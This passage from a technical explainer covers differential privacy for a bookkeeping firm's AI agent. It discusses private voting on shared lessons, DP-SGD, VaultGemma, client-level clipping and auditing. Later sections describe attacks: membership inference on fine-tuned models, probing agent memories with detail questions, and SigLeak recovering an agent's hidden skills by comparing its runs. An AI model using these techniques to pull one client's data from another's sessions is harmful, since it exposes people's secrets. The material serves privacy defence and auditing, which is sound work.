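The figures in that table are for protecting a single vote. A client who casts 1,024 votes over the years has a total ε of 512, and the tree does not prevent this.

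Methods that rely on δ do even worse. If a method guarantees (ε, δ) for one event, the general formula for $k$ events is

$$\Big(k\varepsilon,\ \delta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e^{j\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the second number passes 1 at the 27th event, and a δ of 1 permits anything.

To protect the client, the firm has to cap what each client contributes. If every client gets one vote a year, the guarantee for a vote, ε = 0.5, also covers the client's whole year. But if the 40 supporters of the date-format lesson vote in different weeks, the noise in the running total at the end of the year has a standard deviation of about 20. The firm would need a threshold of about 55 votes to keep unsupported lessons off the list, and the date-format lesson would have only a 23% chance of passing it. A single list at the end of the year would almost certainly include the lesson.

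The cap also discards A's second discovery of the year, however useful it is. If votes renew every January, a client's privacy loss reaches ε = 5 after ten years, because B keeps the old lists. A lifetime cap would prevent that, but the agent would eventually learn only from new clients.

### Clients who react to what they see

A published lesson changes how agents work the following week, which changes the next votes. The original analyses of the tree method assumed that the data did not depend on earlier outputs. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* that such an analysis still holds when outputs affect later data, if the method draws fresh noise in every round and the shared history can't change the privacy loss from the one event that differs between the two datasets being compared. The tree method meets both conditions.

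They also address a problem that arises when hiding whether someone took part at all. Suppose the firm updates its model after every 100 tasks. If A adds one task early on, the last task of that batch moves into the next batch, which pushes that batch's last task into the one after, and so on. One extra task changes every later batch, whereas most earlier proofs allow a change at only one position.

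The remedy is to hold tasks in a buffer and release them in batches of random size, between $U$ and $2U$. Because the batch boundaries are random, one extra task affects at most two neighbouring batches. The guarantee then covers every version of the model and when each version appears, so B can't infer a burst of work for A from an early update. Buffering delays learning, and $U$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. That is about 55 tasks, before a constant factor, if the buffer's share of the privacy budget is ε = 0.25 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

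The protected unit is still one event. For a client with many tasks, Chan and colleagues use the formula above, with its exploding δ.

### Prompts tuned on private records

A firm can also let its records shape the whole prompt. DP-OPT, a method from 2024, builds a prompt one word fragment at a time. According to Lin and colleagues, models on the data owner's side propose fragments from private examples, and a noisy procedure selects among them. The observer is an outside model provider, which receives only the finished prompt.

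*DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the private records away from the language model that writes the prompts. In each of three rounds, that model rewrites complete prompts, and the software then tests six candidates on ten random records each, adds noise to the scores and keeps the best. The guarantee, ε ≤ 0.71 with δ = 10⁻⁵, protects each of the 200 records individually against anyone who sees the prompts or the noisy scores. The firm still has to trust the model that does the test tasks, because it reads the raw records.

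On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DP-ES averaged 88.1% over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. DP-OPT averaged 49.5% at ε = 1, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. A method without privacy reached 95.0%.

This is good evidence that DP-ES is stable, but weak evidence that it learns from the records. The score lies between 0 and 1, and with the published settings the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 1. If one prompt solves 90% of problems and another 80%, the better one gets the higher noisy score only about 53% of the time. Most of the 88% must come from what the language model already knew about writing maths prompts. A bookkeeping agent would have to guess the portal's date format, and the noise would mostly hide whether the guess was right.

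The method should work better for a larger firm. With a pool of 2,000, the same ε allows batches of 100, which cuts the noise to 0.1. The firm could also make the client the unit of privacy, without raising ε, by scoring each prompt on a client's average result instead of on single records. Without that change, a client with ten of the 200 records would get ε = 7.1 and a δ of about 1.2%.

### Reading from a private memory

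*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) studies a personal agent that answers an outside app, such as a meal planner. The app never sees the agent's notes, but a long series of suggestions that avoid sugar can reveal that the user has diabetes. The protected unit is one attribute of one user, which in this example means all the notes that could point to diabetes. The observer is the app, which may choose each question based on earlier answers.

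The model that writes the answers doesn't read the notes either. Trusted software chooses a "view" from a fixed public list, such as an instruction to give advice that suits a low-sugar diet. If $u(v)$ measures how well view $v$ fits the notes, and $\Delta$ is the most that a change in the protected notes can move it, the software picks $v$ with probability

$$\Pr[v] \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(v)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

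The software keeps a running total of ε for each attribute. Each choice adds its ε to the total of every attribute whose notes the software read. If a choice would take any of these totals over the cap, the software uses a generic view instead, which adds no ε. In the main experiments the cap was 2 and each choice added 0.67, so an attribute could influence up to three choices.

After 16 questions, a classifier tried to distinguish users who differed only in the protected attribute. Its score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.842 when the model read the raw notes and 0.490 with DP-MemView. A language model scored the answers for using relevant personal information, giving 0.506 with DP-MemView, 0.521 with raw notes and 0.426 with no memory. These figures are for one of three models, but the others showed a similar pattern.

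If many clients shared a store, the privacy unit would have to include all of A's notes and every lesson that draws on them. A's ledger would also have to count reads in every other client's sessions, because B and C can compare answers. With the same settings, A's notes could then influence only three choices ever, across all 1,999 other clients combined. It would be better to make one choice for all clients and publish it, as in the vote.

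A note about two clients must count against both clients' ledgers. When Kim, Min and colleagues deliberately counted only one of the attributes that a read touched, the ledger showed a privacy loss of 2, but the true loss was 4. Their theorem also compares only stores with the same number and arrangement of notes, so it would not hide whether A is a client. The software's choice of which notes to read cannot depend on what they contain, which rules out the usual search for the most relevant ones.

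The choice must also be random every time. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) proposes a similar method for deciding which notes an agent keeps, with one note as the privacy unit, but its agent randomises only when candidates are nearly tied. When there is no near-tie, a single note can make an outcome certain that would otherwise be impossible, and no finite ε can bound that change.

### Clipping and noise in the weights

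Private training of a model usually follows a recipe called DP-SGD. In each step, the software picks every record with a small probability $q$ and computes the record's gradient $g_i$, the change to the weights that would improve the model on that record. It then shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right).$$

Clipping scales down each record's gradient so that its norm is at most $C$. The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum, and updates the weights with the result. One record can move the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is proportional to $C$, so the privacy loss depends only on the sampling rate $q$, $\sigma$ and the number of steps. An accounting program calculates a tighter bound on the total ε over all steps than advanced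 composition does.

The guarantee protects whatever the software clips as one piece. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) trains a model by letting it attempt each problem eight times and rewarding the answers that a program accepts. The method combines the eight gradients and clips the result once, so removing one problem changes the sum by at most $C$. If it clipped each attempt separately, removing one problem could change the sum by $8C$.

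This type of training would suit a bookkeeping agent, with the tax portal's acceptance or rejection of a return as the reward. The privacy unit in the experiments was one problem, and the observer could inspect the weights after every step. At ε = 8, private training raised accuracy by 2.65 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 3.24 points on GSM8K, relative to a control without the reward signal. These gains were 85–90% of those from training without privacy, but on multiple-choice questions about common sense the share was only 45%. Reducing ε to 1 lowered accuracy on MATH by at most 1.2 points.

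The runs lasted only 50 to 100 steps and made fewer than two passes over the data, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that trains for years. The budget also excludes the trial runs that Zhao and colleagues used to choose their settings. They note that a person who contributes several problems gets a weaker guarantee. With their ε and δ, the general formula gives no guarantee to a client who contributes three problems.

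Another approach keeps the sensitive data out of the step that changes the agent. If a company's secrets are in its ratings of the agent's answers, the provider can train a small reward model on those ratings with differential privacy, then use that model to train the agent with no further privacy loss for the ratings. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) does this with 32,000 training examples at ε of 0.5, 1 and 2. The guarantee again protects a single comparison, not all of a rater's comparisons together.

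### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, is the best-known model trained with privacy protection from the first step. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.

Google tested whether the model had memorized its training data by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or near copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some passages. The proof also covers leaks that this test would miss, since it applies to any use of the weights and the test detects only close copies.

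Privacy made the model considerably worse. The table gives scores in per cent on tests of everyday reasoning, easy science and general knowledge.

| Model | HellaSwag (reasoning) | ARC-E (science) | TriviaQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 39.1 | 51.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | 61.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, 2019 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 6.0 |

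Google rated VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma trails non-private models most in general knowledge, which fits the theory, because private training suppresses facts that appear in few sequences.

The guarantee for one sequence gives a client almost no protection. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If a document fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the general formula gives ε = 14. At 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words, the formula's δ exceeds 1 and no guarantee remains. A business with five million words of emails and invoices would have more than 6,000 sequences. An analysis specific to Gaussian noise would give better figures, but the protection would still weaken with each additional sequence.

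Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the announcement on Google's research blog, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. A's purchase of S is a fact of the second kind because it appears throughout A's files. Sinha and McKenna add that protecting the user would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users, which is the case in a bookkeeping firm.

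In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) cited VaultGemma, still Google's main example, as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

### Fine-tuning with the client as the unit

A firm with a few thousand clients would start from a public model and fine-tune it with differential privacy. The resulting accuracy can look good. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026), a small Llama model that learned to classify BBC news articles reached 96.3% accuracy at ε = 9 and 93.1% at ε = 2. A separate test that trained all the weights instead of a small add-on reached only 67% at ε = 0.7. In all of these tests, the privacy guarantee covers a single article.

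Even methods for separate organisations often use this unit. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), clients train on their own data and share only their models' answers to public questions, but the guarantee covers one training example per client. *SDFLoRA* (2026) adds noise only to the part of the model that clients share, as Bietti and colleagues do. But it clips each example or small group of examples instead of a client's whole update, so A's protection weakens with every example A adds.

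To protect the client, the software has to combine all of a client's examples in a training step and clip the result once. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared this with training that protects single records and then applies the group formula. At the same ε per user, clipping each user's whole contribution generally gave a better model, especially when ε was small. The group formula's one advantage is that it works with existing software.

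With client-level clipping, the noise in each step stays the same however many clients take part, so its effect shrinks only as the number of clients in the batch grows. More data from the same clients doesn't reduce it. VaultGemma's average batch held about 518,000 sequences. A firm with 2,000 clients can't put more than 2,000 units in a batch, so at the same σ the noise has about 260 times the effect. Clipping also caps each client's influence at $C$, whether the client has ten tasks or 10,000.

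All these methods require A to trust whoever runs the training. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that trains on data from many devices and lets outsiders verify its privacy guarantees. Such verification would matter most to clients who don't trust the provider.

Noise also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics that were too recent for its original training. Without differential privacy, the source articles supported 37.7% of its claims. The share fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. It was 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics.

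Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model makes up replacements for rare facts it failed to learn instead of leaving them out, because the noise spreads its predictions over more of the wrong words. Facts also had to recur several times in the data before a private model learned them. A bookkeeping agent with private weights might therefore give B a plausible but wrong date format for a portal that few of the firm's clients use.

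## What attacks recover from trained models and shared memories

Adding noise during training reduces a model's accuracy, so a provider may ask whether the noise is necessary. A model trained without noise might retain so little about any one client that nobody could recover it. Researchers test this by attacking models and memories, mostly in two ways. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and guesses whether it was in the training data or the memory. In extraction, the attacker tries to make the model output a record from either.

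Membership alone can reveal a client's secret. If client B can confirm that the note "A is acquiring S" is in the bookkeeping agent's memory, B learns of the acquisition without having to extract anything.

### How researchers score a guess

A membership attack scores each candidate record and labels it a member, meaning that it was in the data, if the score passes a threshold. Researchers test an attack on known members and similar known non-members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

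A common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the AUC can be misleading. In *MRMMIA*, Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) tested attacks on the memories of chat agents, and one simple method reached an AUC of 0.97 on a set of conversations but found no members at a 1% FPR. An attack can also do poorly on average and still be nearly certain about a few records. Researchers therefore report the TPR at a low, fixed FPR, usually 1% or 0.1%.

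How much a positive result proves also depends on what fraction of the candidates are members. Suppose B tests 10,000 statements about A, of which 100 are in the agent's data, with an attack that flags 14.6% of members and 1% of non-members. It flags about 15 statements that are in the data and 99 that are not. A flagged statement therefore has about a one in eight chance of being in the data, which is weak proof but better than the one in a hundred chance before the attack.

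### When an output counts as memorized

Extracting a training passage from a model doesn't prove that the model memorized it, because the passage may have been predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using an earlier technique, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The technique works for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it works equally well for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

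They therefore compare probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole passage $y$ of $\ell$ tokens after a prompt $p$ is a product:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

To decide how high a score is suspicious, the test computes the same score for $N$ similar passages that the model can't have seen. If the candidate were another such passage, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$. Flagging the candidate only if its score ranks in the top 1% therefore gives a false alarm at most 1% of the time, whatever the model.

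On Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of its training passages. The rate for articles written after its training was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions may have been ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A secret such as "A is acquiring S" is shorter than ten tokens, so counting exact outputs works worst for the kind of secret that a client most wants to keep.

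The same method shows that a model can memorize text it is very unlikely to output. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author to set the threshold for memorization. They found that the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the text would appear word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages had a probability near $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts per second, getting one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

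Cooper and colleagues use "extractable memorization" only for text whose probability is above the threshold and that can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts. They also stress that a passage below the threshold may still be in the model, in a form their prompts did not bring out.

### Models trained on web text

The strongest membership attacks take a lot of computation. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, requires the attacker to train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of data, so that about half of the models were trained on any given record. The attacker then checks whether the target model's behavior on the record is closer to that of the models trained on it or to that of the others.

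Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA, a membership inference attack. Their models had between 10 million and a billion parameters and trained on up to 50 million web documents. When each model was trained on its data once, as is typical, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553, hardly better than guessing.

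The attack was stronger when training repeated the same data. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. Against a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Records from late in training were also easier to detect than early ones, which suggests that each client's latest sessions are the most exposed in an agent that never stops learning.

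Success at membership inference did not predict extraction. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Yet it would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest member. A search for copied passages, such as Google's test of VaultGemma, can therefore miss records that another attack detects.

Even LiRA's modest results may overstate how well it works. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) retested it on classifiers for images and purchase records. They trained the classifiers as a careful company would, using standard methods to prevent overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). These methods alone cut the share of members that LiRA found by a factor of 6.2 on average. Starting from a pretrained model as well raised the factor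 to 28.

An attacker also has to set the threshold without seeing the target's training data, which makes claims less reliable. On one image dataset with the stronger training, an average of 67% of LiRA's claims were right when 1% of candidates were members, and the figure varied widely between models. The records it flagged also changed from one training run to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that a person the attack flags can plausibly deny having been in the data. That may reassure a patient in a medical study, but it would help A less, because B could profit from a hint that is right two times in three. The tests included no large language models, so the drop in reliability may be a different size for them.

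### Fine-tuned models

A bookkeeping firm would fine-tune a public model on its clients' records, probably in several passes, and attacks work best on models trained this way.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its public original, using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Even when the prediction is wrong, fine-tuning has usually raised the probability of the correct token if the text was in the training data. The attack trains no reference models. On GPT-2, fine-tuned on 10,000 Wikipedia texts for three passes, it identified 66.3% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, against 17.5% for the best earlier attack.

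The fine-tuning method makes a large difference to how many training records an attack can identify. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which has less room to store individual records. The table gives the share of members that attacks find at a 1% false alarm rate on a set of news articles.

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
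|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

However, LoRA does not guarantee protection. On another set of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of the members of the training set for a Llama 2 model trained with LoRA.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) also compares a fine-tuned model with its original, but over many short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole document. Averaging works less well because fine-tuning makes a field's common terms much more likely in every document, whether or not the model trained on it. Across eleven datasets, the window-based attack identified 14.6% of the training documents at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

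Both attacks need the probability that the model gives to each token. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these probabilities, but some APIs do, and a client that can download the weights can compute them. B's chances of success therefore depend partly on how the firm delivers its agent.

### Which training choices store secrets

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why fine-tuning stores private details. The researchers split a dataset in half and trained one model on each half. A model has memorized a phone number from its own half if it gives that number a much higher probability than the other model does. Comparing the two models cancels out anything both halves teach. The tests used student essays with real personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with made-up patient numbers.

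Models memorized more when they were trained for longer, with higher learning rates or on smaller datasets. Stopping when the error on held-out data was lowest, as is usually advised, prevented much of the memorization but not all of it. With further training, memorization rose until about ten times as many passes over the data, then levelled off. Larger models did not consistently memorize more if training stopped at the right time.

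In one experiment, each invented job applicant had a portal number that a hidden rule determined from details in the application. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorized almost no individual numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could reduce its error only by memorizing each applicant's number. By analogy, the bookkeeping agent's model would learn the tax portal's date format as a rule because thousands of returns show it, but it could learn the price that A will pay for S only by memorizing it.

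Rare secrets were the most exposed. In a set of 2,000 examples, the researchers hid 20 whose answers were random numbers. The model memorized these more strongly than when it trained on the 20 alone, because the other examples kept lowering the overall error, which kept training going. The firm's own quality checks would look normal throughout.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues turned their measurement into a defence, also called TRAP, which penalises the model during training whenever it outperforms the model trained on the other half of the data by too much. TRAP brought memorization close to that of an untrained model with little loss of quality. Differential privacy reduced memorization to the same level but lost most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

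But TRAP comes with no proof, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to it. It also depends on how the files are split. If documents about A's purchase land in both halves, both models learn about it, the difference between them cancels out, and the penalty doesn't apply. The firm would have to keep all of A's files in one half, and even then the purchase might appear in the files of A's bank in the other half.

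### Harmless training that loosens old secrets

Even if a provider trains only on harmless material from now on, its model can leak more of the private data it has already memorized. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) show this in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They used reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Cursor applies to its users' sessions, on about a thousand factual questions containing no personal information.

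Each model was asked for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, both before and after the training. The test excluded addresses that anyone could work out from the person's name.

| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The training had probably made the models better at recalling what they already knew, including addresses. They were not simply guessing more boldly, since recovery of 100 invented addresses stayed at zero in the run that Zhang and Mireshghallah plotted. They had not become less cautious in general either, as DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of the requests both before and after training.

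The evidence covers one type of data from one company, and the "after" figures come from the point in training where recovery peaked. Still, it weakens any assurance based on testing. If a firm checks its model for A's data in March and finds none, an update on clean data in April could make some of it recoverable.

### Questions to a memory

Stored notes are much easier to attack than weights. In the attack that Chen, Pang and Wang propose in *MRMMIA*, the attacker sees only the agent's text answers. To test whether the agent has stored a particular statement, the attacker asks several questions about its details, such as when or where something happened, and asks how the agent knows. An agent that has stored the statement tends to get all the details right, while one inferring from related notes gets only some.

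The attack reached an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 across two widely used memory systems and three sets of conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 45–91% of the stored statements. The agents used a small model with seven billion parameters, and the attacker needed the exact wording of the statement.

Chen, Pang and Wang attack an agent that already draws on the targeted memory, without assuming that the attacker can read other users' memories. If B's sessions search only B's notes, B's questions can't reach A's notes. But if the firm pools its lessons, B can test any guess about them by questioning the agent and will often get a reliable answer.

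The memory survey by Lin, Hao and colleagues describes two results that go beyond checking a guess. The ADAM attack uses the agent's answers to estimate what kinds of records the memory holds, then adapts its questions to draw out new records. In tests with invented users, the MemLeak project traced leaks between users to a search that pooled everyone's entries. Separate stores, a filter by owner and an ownership check on the search results each stopped the leaks. Like other access checks, these would not stop a leak through a shared lesson.

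### Skills inferred from behaviour

A firm might keep its shared lessons hidden and let clients see only the agent's work. Geng, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this keeps a skill secret in *Agent Skills Matter*. Their program, SigLeak, gives the agent ordinary tasks twice, once normally and once with a request not to use any skills. A language model then compares the visible steps and writes the procedure that seems to explain the difference.

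SigLeak does not require asking the agent for its skill or knowing which answers are correct. With 12 pairs of tasks, it produced skills that raised an agent's success rate by an average of 6.88 percentage points over working without one. In tests on five kinds of task, including spreadsheets and web search, it did at least as well as three alternatives in nearly every setting. Those alternatives included writing a skill from the task description alone and directly asking the agent to reveal its instructions.

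SigLeak recovers a method rather than a fact about a client, but a method can also be a trade secret. If the agent has turned client A's way of collecting late payments into a shared skill, client B can learn it by watching the agent collect from B's own debtors. Noninterference would forbid this, but a rule that only hides the skill file would still allow it.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

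A successful attack proves a leak if the test includes proper non-members, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that nothing leaks, because someone may find a better attack. For the models that Chen, Du and colleagues attacked, the measured leak almost tripled between the old attacks and the new, although the models had not changed.

Differential privacy limits every possible attack, and the proof is short. Let $D$ be the data with A's records and $D'$ the data without them. However clever the attack is, in the end it looks at what the system released and says "in" or "out". Let $E$ be the set of outputs for which it says "in". Then the TPR is the probability of $E$ under $D$, and the FPR is the probability of $E$ under $D'$, so the definition of differential privacy gives

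$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[f(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(D') \in E] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

Applying the definition to the outputs that the attack labels "out" gives a second limit, $1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$. The table uses the tighter of the two limits, with δ = 0.

| ε | Most members an attack can find at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
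|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the best possible attack is only a little better than random guessing, which finds 1% of members at a 1% false alarm rate. At ε = 8, the limit on attacks is useless at that rate. It starts to matter only when attackers accept very few false alarms. If they accept one in 100,000, they can find at most 3% of members.

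In the vote on shared lessons, which had ε = 0.5, an attacker who saw one published list and accepted a 1% false alarm rate could detect A's vote at most 1.6% of the time. Like the guarantee, this limit applies only to the chosen unit, here the client.

The limit also holds after any further training that doesn't use A's data, because that training is a calculation on something already released. Reinforcement learning on harmless facts might make such a model recall more, but it could not let an attack exceed the limit.

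### Auditing from below

The inequality also works in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

An auditor can use this to check a provider's claim. Suppose a provider promises client-level ε = 1 and an attack finds 10% of clients with a 1% false-alarm rate. The formula gives an ε of at least 2.3, so the promise is false unless the auditor was very lucky. One possible cause is software that clips each example instead of each client's whole contribution.

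An audit cannot show that ε is small. The next table applies the formula, with δ = 0, to the attacks on fine-tuned models, each at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Models | Attack | Members found | ε must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoRA, news articles | Ilić and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| Average of eleven datasets | Best earlier attack | 5.2% | 1.6 |
| Average of eleven datasets | Chen, Du and colleagues | 14.6% | 2.7 |
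| GPT-2, all weights, Wikipedia | Best earlier attack | 17.5% | 2.9 |
| GPT-2, all weights, Wikipedia | Ilić and colleagues | 66.3% | 4.2 |

None of these models was trained with differential privacy, so none had a guaranteed ε. Reporting 0.4 as the LoRA model's privacy level would be badly wrong.

The number of clients also limits what an audit can show. Suppose the bookkeeping firm trains on a random 1,000 of its 2,000 clients, and the attack correctly identifies whether each client was included. With 95% confidence in each rate, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.3% and the TPR as low as 99.7%. The auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 5.8, even if the model reproduces its training data word for word. Adding invented clients with very unusual records can improve the odds of finding a flaw, because the guarantee has to hold for any client.

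### Whether a large ε protects in practice

Companies often deploy differential privacy with an ε of 7 or more. At ε = 7, the formal limit on B's odds would allow a 50% suspicion to rise to 99.9%, which is almost no guarantee. But in experiments, differential privacy with an ε of 8 or more has been highly effective against the best known attacks.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, attribute the gap to the theory's assumption that the attacker knows every record except one. Real attackers usually know only what kind of people or companies the data came from. Lowy and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, practical membership privacy, which assumes the attacker knows a pool of $2n$ records and that a random half of them were used for training, but not which half. In some populations,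 a common method of private selection with ε = 7.5 has a parameter of only 0.1 under this definition, so such an attacker guesses membership correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

The weaker property can't replace differential privacy. Lowy and colleagues prove that a method can satisfy the weaker property with a small parameter and still fail differential privacy for every finite ε. Their simulations also show less protection when the data varies more, because an unusual record stands out.

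*Stolen Memories* (2019) tested models trained with differential privacy against an attack that inspects a model's internals. The results suggested that the protection may work only when ε is sufficiently small, so a large ε may not help in practice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' test with 20 rare secrets had similar results. At the loosest privacy setting, the model trained with differential privacy leaked as much as an ordinary LoRA model, and the settings that stopped the leak made the model's error several times larger.

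A large ε therefore probably does protect typical records from attackers who know little, and it is better than no noise. But a planned acquisition is not a typical record, and B knows its own files, deals with S, and may already suspect something. In a firm with only three clients, B and C could pool their files and know everything in the training data except what came from A. The theory assumes an attacker with this much knowledge, but the reassuring analysis does not consider one.
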